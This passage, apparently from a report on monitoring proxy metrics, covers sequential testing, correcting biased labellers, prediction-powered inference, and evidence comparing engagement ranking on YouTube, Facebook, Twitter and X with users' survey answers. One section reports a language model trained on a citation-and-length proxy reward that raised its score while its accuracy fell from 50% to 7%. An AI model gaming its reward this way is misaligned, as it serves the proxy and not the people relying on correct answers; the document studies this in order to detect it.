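Comparing two groups each day can reveal smaller effects. In one Pinterest experiment, a single round of direct labelling put a category's prevalence at 3.83% in the control group and 3.67% in the treatment group, a difference that could easily be chance. The bucket method gave a daily estimate for each group, and the treatment group's was consistently lower, by an average of 4.2%. Xu and colleagues counted the days on which the difference was positive or negative, and found that chance would produce such a lopsided count less than once in 1,000 times. This calculation treats the days as independent, but the same users stay in each group, so a chance difference between the groups could recur every day. The method correctly found no effect in an experiment that only changed a menu icon, but that is only one check.

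### Looking every week

These calculations apply to a single comparison planned in advance, but a team with a dashboard will look every week. If nothing has changed and the team compares each of twelve weeks with the same baseline at the 5% level, it has about a 32% chance of at least one false alarm. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on A/B tests, calls ordinary significance tests "wholly unreliable" when people make decisions while continuously monitoring results. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated an experiment with no effect, testing after every ten respondents. Ordinary tests gave far too many false positives, while a test designed for continuous monitoring kept the false positive rate below 5%.

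The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of planned looks. With twelve looks, a change must reach about 2.9 standard errors to count, which the fall in the example still does. This raises the minimum detectable effect from 3.1 points to 4.1. *Group sequential designs*, which set the thresholds for all the planned looks together, raise it less. But Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, warn that the standard thresholds assume each new batch of data is independent, whereas platform metrics are strongly correlated from day to day.

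Another approach lets the operator check for a change after every answer. It works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1. To test whether the "worth your time" rate has fallen from 62% to 58%, it multiplies the stake by 0.58/0.62 after each yes and by 0.42/0.38 after each no, and raises an alarm if the stake reaches 20. If the true rate is still 62%, the stake stays at 1 on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the rate has fallen to 58%, an alarm typically takes about 900 answers. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes the same inequality as the formal guarantee behind this kind of continuous monitoring.

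The bet treats the original 62% as exact, although it is an estimate. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) handles this by comparing a cautiously high estimate of the system's original error with a cautiously low estimate of its error since deployment. Its method raises an alarm only if the second estimate exceeds the first by more than a tolerance the operator chose in advance, so changes that do little harm don't trigger one.

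### When the labeller's mistakes change

Statistical tests can show that a measured rate has changed, but the cause may be the labeller. If a labeller catches a share r of violations and wrongly flags a share f of acceptable posts, then

measured prevalence = r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence)

Suppose true prevalence is 0.1%, recall r is 90% and the false positive rate f is 0.1%. Measured prevalence is then 0.19%. If f rises to 0.2%, measured prevalence rises to 0.29%, an increase of about 53%, even though true prevalence hasn't changed. If recall instead fell from 90% to 80%, measured prevalence would fall by only about 5%, because there are so few violations to miss. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat sudden rises in rare violations as suspect until someone has checked them.

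The *Rogan–Gladen correction*, published in 1978 for medical screening tests, reverses the formula:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

With the right values of r and f, the corrected figure is 0.1% both before and after the change. But if the operator keeps using the old f, it rises to 0.21%, so an out-of-date correction can be worse than none.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same danger when comparing two language models. How much the correction magnifies errors depends on *Youden's J*, r − f, which is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one labelling model had a J of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Applying the same error rates to both models can then reverse the result, and in one of Fiedler's comparisons the corrected estimates ranked the less accurate model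 higher with high confidence. An operator who compares June with January using January's error rates takes a similar risk.

Measuring a small f directly takes a lot of reviewing. People would have to check about 23,500 acceptable posts on each occasion to tell 0.1% from 0.2% with the usual 80% probability. Reviewing a random sample of the views that the labeller flagged takes less work. In the example, 47% of flagged views were true violations at first. That share falls to 31% if f doubles, but rises to 66% if the measured rise is real. About 140 flagged views on each occasion are enough to detect the fall to 31%.

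Pinterest publishes uncorrected figures by default. It applies the correction when f reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the gap between model labels and human labels nears the minimum detectable effect. It estimates the error rates from a random part of each day's sample, because convenient test cases could give the wrong rates for what users see.

The correction also adds uncertainty. *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* describes how the job site Indeed used a language model to estimate what share of its poor job recommendations it could fix with information it already had. The model labelled about 4,000 records, 56.4% of them as fixable. People reviewed about 100 of those records and found that the model had a recall of 73.5% and a false positive rate of 22.2%. The corrected share was 66.6%, with a 95% interval from 47.9% to 85.3%. If the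 100 records were a random sample, an estimate based only on the reviewers' labels would have had a margin of error of about 9 points, about half that of the corrected estimate.

### Combining many machine labels with few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* uses both sets of labels more efficiently. It starts from the human average and adjusts it for how typical the reviewed items were, according to the machine. Suppose a language model predicts that 66% of 40,000 random views were worth the viewer's time. For 400 of these views the platform also has the viewers' answers. The model predicts yes for 67% of the 400, and 59% of the viewers said yes. The estimate is

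59% + (66% − 67%) = 58%

The model overestimates satisfaction by 8 points, but this bias cancels out because it affects both of the model's figures equally. According to *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), the method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model. The human-labelled items must be a random sample of the same traffic.

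The operator's gain depends on how well the model predicts people's answers. The 400 human answers alone give a standard error of 2.5 points. If the model agrees with 90% of them, the combined estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points, about what 1,000 human answers alone would give. If it agrees with 80%, the standard error is 2.2 points, which is hardly an improvement. A worse model would make the estimate less precise than the human answers alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) prevents this by multiplying the adjustment by a weight λ, which it sets close to zero when the model is uninformative. With 80% agreement, the best λ is about 0.6 and the standard error falls to 2.0 points.

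*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction when both use a random human sample. Rogan–Gladen remains useful when an operator already has error rates from another source and has good reason to think they still apply.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for using the same idea to plan a sample. With plenty of machine labels and the best λ, the 4,000 answers in the twelve-week example could fall to about 2,600 at 80% agreement, or 1,450 at 90%, without losing precision.

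*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combined this method with continuous monitoring. Its monitor received one true label and 15 machine labels at each step. In one test, a question-answering model received harder questions from step 200, and its average error passed the permitted limit at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only true labels. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the error passed the limit at step 600, and the alarms came at about step 760 for the combined monitor and 800 for the one that used only true labels. A monitor with no true labels never raised an alarm.

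Machine labels therefore shortened the delay by only 12% to 20%. Better labelling models helped more, and the strongest one brought the alarm in the first test forward to about step 450. The delays are long partly because the monitor tracks the average error since deployment, so a long period of good performance can hide a recent decline. Most of the experiments allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. An operator who wants fewer false alarms would have to wait longer.

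### Finding the cause

When an alarm sounds, the operator can run five checks, beginning with the labels.

| Check | A difference means | No difference means |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel the same items from before and after the change | The judge has changed | The judge is consistent, though perhaps consistently wrong |
| Run the labeller again on a fixed gold set | A technical fault or random variation | The labelling system is stable |
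| Compare its accuracy on new and old gold items | It misjudges new kinds of content | It copes with the new content |
| Label one sample under the old and new policies | The definition explains that part of the change | The new wording did not cause the change |
| Compare users of the new system with the holdout | The new system caused that part of the change | Something outside the system probably caused it |

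Relabelling comes first because it's quick and shows whether the other label checks are urgent. Pinterest's estimates count views, so one mislabelled post with a huge audience can distort them. Pinterest's staff label the same posts again and send experts the flagged ones that affect the estimate most. If the experts confirm a bias, Pinterest measures the error rates again and corrects the estimates for the affected days. When a popular post is flagged for several days in a row, experts decide whether the policy is ambiguous, the post represents a new threat or the labeller is wrong.

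The two gold-set checks distinguish faults that look alike in the daily figures. Tian and colleagues attribute a changed score on the fixed set to causes such as a software bug, a change in a program the system depends on, or randomness in the model's answers. If a labeller passes the fixed-set check but fails on new items, the operator should revise the labeller's instructions instead of looking for a bug.

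When a policy changes, reviewers need to label the same sample under both the old and new versions. If measured prevalence rises from 0.20% to 0.30% after the change, but the later sample is still at 0.20% under the old rule, the change in definition explains the whole rise. After Pinterest's experts relabel the gold set for a new policy, the company tests every labeller only against the new labels. It sometimes also relabels earlier samples so that the trend uses a single definition.

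The holdout comparison comes last because a bad labeller can distort it too. If the labeller wrongly flags a style of video that the new ranker promotes, the new ranker will look worse than the old one even when it isn't. Once the labels have passed the other checks, a gap between the groups is good evidence that the new ranker is responsible. If the groups have moved together, the cause is more likely to be a news event, a change in users' tastes or something else that affects both groups, such as uploaders' response to the new ranker.

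When viewers are the judges, a platform can't ask them in June for a fresh opinion of a video they watched in January, so it has to rely on identical survey wording, stable response rates and the holdout.

There is little evidence on how well such procedures work in practice. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated it in live use. They also found that tools automate detection much more than investigation, which still depends heavily on people.

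### Outcomes that arrive late

For some systems, the true outcome takes months to appear. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental health classifier that gradually became less precise. When true outcomes were available immediately, an alarm set for a 5% fall in precision went off soon after the decline began. With realistic delays of months or years, it never went off during the simulation. Monitoring the inputs didn't help, because the most important ones showed no detectable change.

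Late data can also be biased. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that one kind of continuous monitoring stays valid with late labels, provided the delay is unrelated to the outcome. Survey answers can easily break this condition. Suppose 60% of viewers are satisfied, and 80% of satisfied viewers but only 50% of the others answer on the first day. The first day's answers would be 71% positive, even if everyone eventually replies. A chart with complete data for older weeks and partial data for the latest one would seem to end with an improvement even if satisfaction hadn't changed. Comparing only first-day answers from each week avoids this, as long as people's answering habits don't change.

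Expert review of a sample of this week's predictions can partly substitute for outcomes that won't be known for a long time. When the outcomes arrive, the operator should use them to check the experts as well as the system.

### A rolling correlation as an alarm

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) propose tracking a single number, the correlation between the proxy and the true outcome over a moving window of recent items. They expect it to be near 1 for a healthy proxy and to fall to zero or below as the proxy fails.

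They tested this while training a language model on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy rewarded only citations, legal jargon and length. The proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training, while the model's accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. Most of its responses no longer contained an answer in the required form, probably at least in part because they had grown so long that the length limit cut off the end.

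Over windows of 128 responses, the correlation stayed near zero, often dipped below it, and ended at −0.02. This shows that the proxy was bad, but a drift alarm needs a fall from a healthier level, and there was no clear fall. With 128 responses, chance alone can move a correlation by about 0.17 in either direction. Sahoo and Shenk did only one training run and calculated the correlation after it ended, so they did not test it as a live alarm.

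In the twelve-week example, the correlation between length of view (counted as 1, 2 or 3 minutes) and "worth your time" answers is only 0.19 before the launch, even though watch time is then a useful guide. It falls to 0.07 by the end. With 4,000 answers each time, this fall is far too large to be chance, but with 128 it would be only about one standard error. The alarm would also miss a severe decline if satisfaction fell by 10 points at every length of view, because the correlation would still be 0.19.

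A drop in correlation can also be a false alarm. Correlation shrinks when scores become more alike, as they do among a feed's top-ranked videos or when nearly every response reaches the length limit, even if the relation between proxy and target is unchanged. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to training such systems, recommends a correlation check but treats a low or unstable value only as a warning. It adds that a high value is not enough, since a correlation that holds in normal conditions can fail in unusual ones.

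The measure of truth also matters. Sahoo and Shenk scored a correct answer as 1, a wrong one as −1 and a missing one as 0. Before training, 50% of the model's responses were correct and 40% were wrong, for an average of 0.10. After training, 7% were correct and about 4% were wrong, for an average of about 0.03. The average barely moved because missing answers replaced both right and wrong ones. A count of correct answers would have shown the drop.

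## Checking a recommender system: engagement against what users say

Recommender systems usually use engagement as a proxy, and the most direct way to check it is to ask users about what they saw. Their answers often disagree with the engagement data. Most of the public evidence compares the two at only one date, so it often can't show whether a proxy was wrong from the start or got worse as companies optimised for it.

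### Why people engage with things they don't want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with the example of a host serving potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may want more chips, or may hope the host will put them out of reach. A host who looks only at what guests eat will refill the bowl either way. Refilling it would probably be right if it held salad.

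Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and whether to stay when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. They treat the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants.

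The model has four quantities. While the reflective self is still interested, an item is worth v to it on average. To consume an item, the user gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. An item makes the impulsive self want another with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

A visit then has two phases. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user gains v − W per item. In the second, the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average and costs W each time. Adding the phases gives

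session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p)

The platform can observe session length but not utility. In the following example, v is 2 and W is 1, so each wanted item adds 1 to utility and each unwanted one subtracts 1.

| Content in the feed | q | p | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
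| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as users will accept | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both produce sessions of eight items, so an A/B test on session length would rate them equally, although one is worth four times as much to the user as the other. If the platform makes the last feed any more moreish, utility becomes negative and the user quits "cold turkey". Engagement would rise steadily and then drop to zero.

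In this example, session length is a bad guide to how moreish content should be from the start, because every increase in p lowers utility. But moreish content is often more enjoyable too, so suppose instead that v = 2 + 0.8p. Utility then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls to zero when p is about 0.9. Session length rises throughout, from 5 items to 6 and then to nearly 14. A platform that tested session length early would find that it tracked utility well, but the measure would fail later under more optimisation.

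The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that users can predict how much they will get out of a visit and that the reflective self is always right, though someone who enjoys an idle evening of videos might dispute the second assumption. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so retention, the rate at which users come back, is better evidence of value than session length. But users keep returning until their utility falls to zero, so a platform can have excellent retention while doing them hardly any good.

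### YouTube's move from clicks to surveys

YouTube switched its ranking of suggested videos from clicks to watch time in March 2012 and later announced the same change for search. In a post that year, it gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example of what the old ranking had rewarded.

YouTube judged the switch a success because people clicked less and watched more. It also cited a rise in average view length as a "solid indication" that the recommended videos were more engaging. The new ranking increased watch time, as it was meant to, but these figures don't measure whether viewers were happier. The company had another reason to like the new proxy, since more viewing brought more opportunities to earn revenue for its partners.

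Uploaders soon tried to exploit the change. Some shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others lengthened theirs to accumulate more viewing time. YouTube told both groups that this could backfire, because it was optimising for the length of the whole viewing session. The post doesn't say how many uploaders tried either tactic or whether it worked.

Watch time also included time that people regretted. In its 2021 account, YouTube gives the example of an employee who stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. In 2015, the company noticed tabloid-style videos on home pages, which led to the demotion described earlier. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured partly with viewer surveys.

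Clicks were a flawed measure from the start, because people click before they have seen the video. Misleading thumbnails probably made them a worse measure over time, since ranking by views gave uploaders a reason to use such thumbnails. The three years between the switch to watch time and the tabloid problem are consistent with watch time gradually becoming a worse measure, but YouTube may have been slow to notice a fault that was always there.

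YouTube denies that its worst content is its most engaging. It says it has no evidence that "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, are more engaging on average. It also says that flat-Earth videos get far fewer views than videos that say the Earth is round. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. Both claims could be true, since the two services differ and YouTube's flat-Earth comparison counts total views, not how people react to a video once they see it.

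### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017, people were commenting, liking and resharing less on Facebook than before, according to internal charts described in Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. That December, the company planned a new metric for ranking posts, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI).

In January 2018, Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product teams would focus on helping people have more meaningful interactions instead of helping them find relevant content. According to Fortune (2018), the company would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers and brands, and people would probably spend less time on Facebook. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, Mosseri (2018), the head of its news feed, described the aim as more connection with people and less "consuming media in isolation".

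The target was therefore the quality of people's interactions, but the proxy measured their number. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes the points the Wall Street Journal found in internal documents.

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare, or RSVP | 30 |

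Facebook then multiplied the points by factors that depended on how the people involved knew each other.

Facebook gave emoji reactions ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") five times the value of a like because they suggested that a post had made a stronger emotional impression (Nieman Lab, 2021). They may indicate stronger emotion, but an angry reaction doesn't show whether the reader was glad to have seen the post.

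Staff saw the danger early, as Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. In an extract published by Machine Learning Times, one employee warns that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replies, "It's possible." In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. This part of the formula was arguably wrong from the start, since someone could predict the fault from the definition alone.

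There are also signs that the formula got worse as publishers adapted to it. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe an email that Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, sent to Facebook in autumn 2018. Peretti complained that the most divisive posts were going viral, which gave publishers an incentive to make more of them. A BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of which criticised BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals, by contrast, struggled.

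At 30 points each, 16,000 significant comments would score the same as 480,000 likes. The formula did not distinguish arguments from pleasant conversations. Peretti stood to gain from more traffic, so the complaint is not neutral evidence, but publishers did have a reason to respond as it described. As with padded videos in the twelve-week example, a holdout would not fully reveal this effect.

Facebook also surveyed users about the change, and Cunningham and colleagues collected results from leaked documents. In a 2018 comparison with a holdout, 0.5% more people reported the highest level of satisfaction under MSI ranking. A later analysis of large samples found barely significant or non-significant effects on users' satisfaction with the feed, its relevance, and whether it showed people important to them. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users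 with the recent MSI changes and a six-month holdout.

These surveys offer little support for the claim that the formula made interactions more meaningful, but they don't show that it made users miserable. Questions about the whole service are not very sensitive to ranking changes. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop agreed that most changes affect overall satisfaction too little for a platform to detect reliably, and an internal Facebook document called such measures "often too noisy" for everyday product decisions.

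Facebook learned more by asking users whether individual posts were good or bad for the world. In 2020 it found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% or 2%, received more "bad" answers and fewer "good" ones than average. An operator should expect this pattern if extreme scores mostly reflect errors in the proxy. The scores also seem to have had a heavy tail. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, an average post scored a few hundred points, while some scored a billion or more.

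The match with the theory is suggestive but incomplete, because a post's reach depends on more than its score. The survey question also may not have been neutral. Former employees have said that Facebook chose the "good for the world" wording because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

Facebook eventually changed its ranking formula most for subjects where engagement seemed to be the worst guide to quality. In a 15-day test in 2020, it added predicted answers to its "worth your time" survey to the ranking of political posts, which reduced views of misinformation by 12%. In 2021, it stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. The company had decided that a comment was a poor sign of value on an election post, even if it was still a useful sign on a photo of a friend's baby.

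### Asking Twitter users about each post

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter from outside the company. In 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and covered the page so that nobody could read them in advance. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. This chronological timeline reflects whom the user chose to follow, so differences between the two timelines show what the ranking added.

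Participants then went through all of these tweets in random order and said whether each was political, what emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the average difference, in standard deviations, between the tweets the algorithm chose and the chronological ones.

| Participants' answers | All tweets | Political tweets only |
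|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the answers were normally distributed, a difference of 0.75 would mean that a random political tweet from the algorithm's selection was angrier than a random chronological one about 70% of the time. With a difference of 0.18, participants would prefer the chronological tweet about 55% of the time.

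The political tweets the algorithm selected were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, participants felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the tweets' content, and the results were broadly the same.

The last row of the table matters most for testing engagement as a proxy. Overall, participants slightly preferred what the algorithm chose, so engagement was a somewhat useful guide to what they wanted. For political tweets, however, the algorithm's choices went against their preferences. An operator who checked only the average would have missed this, which is a good reason to compare engagement with users' answers separately for each major topic.

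Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline, so it had evidence that the algorithm was working. The audit could not show whether the proxy had deteriorated, because it covered only two weeks. It may also understate the algorithm's influence. Over several years, people may have learned to write the kind of tweets the algorithm promotes and followed accounts it showed them, which would affect the chronological timeline too.

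The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. In the study, 53% were aged 18 to 34 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Answering questions about twenty tweets is also more tiring than scrolling past them, although the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks.

### Users' values and X's feed

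In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the feed on X, formerly Twitter, with what users care about more generally. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants stated their values using a standard list of 19, such as caring, tradition and universal concern. The researchers used a language model trained on human labels to classify which of these values each post expressed.

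A browser extension collected posts from the accounts people followed and from the ranked "For You" feed. For each user, the researchers ranked the 19 values by how much that person cared about them. They then compared this ranking with how often posts from followed accounts expressed each value, and with how strongly the algorithm promoted posts expressing it. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and −1 would mean one was the reverse of the other.

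The average correlation was 0.30 for the accounts people followed, but −0.15 for what the algorithm promoted from those accounts. People had chosen accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm tended to select posts that didn't match those values. Differences between kinds of engagement help explain this.

| Compared with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
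| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, while replies did not. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement, but X's published code had given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which users argue with a post they dislike, and the algorithm counts the reply as interest and shows them more posts to argue with.

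If so, the proxy would get worse with use, but the study didn't follow users for long enough to see this. The evidence on replies is also thin. The personal engagement data contained 961 labelled likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only 6.8% of these, or about 65, were replies. Epstein and colleagues say their explanation still needs a causal test. The main result is more secure, because a replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20), though it found a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04).

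A person's values are a less direct measure of what they want to see than the question in the Twitter audit. Someone who cares deeply about kindness might still want to read about a war. But asking participants here about the feed as a whole would have made it look closer to their values than it was. The values they thought the algorithm promoted correlated positively with their own, at 0.03 for Democrats and 0.16 for Republicans.

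Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the algorithm no longer favours replies in this way. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier agreed that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait", and said that X had recently multiplied its weight by 15 for posts by friends. Bier claimed that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but gave no data or definition. The idea is sensible, since replies to friends are more likely to be conversation, and less likely to be argument, than replies to strangers.

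### Adding survey answers to the ranking

Some platforms now use survey answers to help choose posts as well as to evaluate them. Meta did this with the Facebook Reels survey described earlier, which asks viewers how well a video matches their interests. It first used the answers to test its existing rules for guessing people's interests from their behaviour. Viewers agreed with only 48.3% of the matches that the rules identified as good.

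Meta then trained a small model to predict the survey answers, using the main ranking model's predictions of engagement and other data as inputs.

| | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: correct verdicts on all videos | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: real matches that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the videos in the test were real matches, so picking videos at random would have given a precision of 39%, only modestly worse than the old rules. Calling every video a poor match would have been correct about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rules were. Out of 1,000 videos, the old rules would pick about 370, of which about 178 would be real matches. The new model would pick about 411, of which about 260 would be real matches.

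The ranking now gives a modest boost to videos with high predicted interest and demotes those with low predicted interest. In a test on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the company's content rules fell by 0.34%.

This account comes from Meta, which was promoting the product. The improvement in ratings is also not fully independent evidence, because Meta trained the model to predict answers to the same survey. Still, engagement and ratings rose together, so better matching doesn't seem to have reduced activity. The old rules performed badly in the first test Meta describes, but without an earlier test we can't tell whether they had ever worked better.

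Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, another team at Meta, looked for a survey question that would predict whether people come back. In *Retentive Relevance*, they compared three surveys shown after randomly selected videos in 18 countries, with between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers each. One asked whether the video matched the viewer's interests, another asked whether it was worth their time, and the new one asked how likely they were to return to the platform to see more posts like it.

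The researchers then predicted whether each person would come back the next day from their past behaviour, with and without their survey answer. Without the survey answer, the model was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the answer to the new question raised this to 83.0%, while the other two questions made no significant difference. The new question also raised accuracy from 73% to 76% for people who had little history on the service.

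This doesn't make the question about returning the best measure of what viewers value. People's answers to it correlate with their answers on "worth your time" (0.63 across users and types of content), but it asks directly about the behaviour the company wants to predict. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a person may correctly expect to return to a feed that does them little good. The finding that "worth your time" adds nothing to predictions of retention could mean that it is a weak question, or that value and retention differ.

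Bakhshi and colleagues also put predicted answers into a live ranking system for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, with a margin of error of ±0.026. Signs of annoyance fell by more, with 1.4% less reported content and 2.6% fewer clicks on "not interested". They acknowledge that a next-day prediction and a two-week test can't establish any longer-term benefit to users.

### The case for engagement

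Ranking by engagement brings people back, which is a considerable advantage over the alternatives. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they had kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years. Those users spent substantially less time on the service and were less likely to keep using it.

| Platform | Effect of a more chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Time spent down 3% after 10 days, and still falling |
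| Facebook, 2020 | Time spent down 20% on average over three months |
| Instagram, 2020 | Time spent down 10% on average over three months |
| Twitter, long-term holdout from 2016 | About 38% fewer tweets seen per day |

Independent evidence is consistent with this. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* reports on a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Those who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more engaged.

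Retention is some evidence that users benefit from the ranked feeds, though it doesn't measure how much. If the feeds were worse than nothing for most people, many of them should have quit. In all these comparisons, people with the ranked feed might be in the second phase of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, scrolling after they have stopped enjoying it, but that explains long sessions better than return visits.

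Replacing a flawed ranking system with a chronological feed can make some things worse. In the 2020 experiments, the chronological feed increased the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. On Twitter, the chronological group saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" tweets. The platforms' ranked feeds also used measures of quality, so these figures don't show that ranking by engagement alone filters out bad content.

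Survey answers are also hard to predict. With the correlation of about 0.2 mentioned earlier, the platform's predictions explained only about 4% of the variation in people's answers. Some platforms found that the same model's performance varied by subject, for example between cats and politics. A weak prediction can still help when there are many posts to choose from. If both predictions and answers were normally distributed, showing only the top 10% of posts by predicted answer would raise the average answer by 0.35 standard deviations.

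To deal with weak predictions, the *Retentive Relevance* test acted only on confident ones. It boosted a video when the predicted chance of a favourable answer was above 76%, demoted it when the chance was below 38%, and made no change in between. At these thresholds, about 80% of the boosts and 60% of the demotions were correct.

Even perfect predictions of what people say they want might have unwelcome effects. Milli and colleagues tested this by re-ranking about twenty tweets for each participant according to whether that person had said they wanted to see more like them. The resulting top ten contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's choices and made readers happier.

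But most of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Participants objected more to hostility towards their own side, so that fell while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Epstein's team has built a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by users' stated values, and Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* reports Epstein's similar concern that the extension could end up echoing users' tastes.

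This might partly reflect the small selection of tweets. About half came from the engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. Milli and colleagues also tried changing how the re-ranking broke ties. When a participant had given several tweets the same answer, it favoured tweets without hostility to either side instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side than the other timelines did. To make this change, the researchers had to decide that hostility is bad even when readers don't object to it, a judgment they could not have drawn from any survey of readers' preferences.

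## Checking a classifier: moderation, sepsis alerts and flu estimates

Viewers can judge whether a video was worth their time, but checking a *classifier*, a system that sorts items into categories, usually requires someone else to judge, for example, whether a post breaks a rule or a patient has a disease. The cases the classifier missed are the hardest to check because its records don't mark them as mistakes. A metric that covers only the cases it caught can look excellent even when the classifier misses nearly everything it should catch.

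### Facebook's proactive rate

For years, Facebook publicised the share of removed hate speech that it had found before any user reported it. Meta's *Proactive rate* defines this metric as the number of items the company found and acted on before a report, divided by the total number it acted on. If A is the number of posts removed before a report and U is the number removed after one, the rate is

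A / (A + U)

Posts that nobody removes don't appear in the formula. The table shows what this can do, using invented figures.

| Situation | Hateful posts | Removed before a report | Removed after a report | Proactive rate | Share of hateful posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 40% | 10% |
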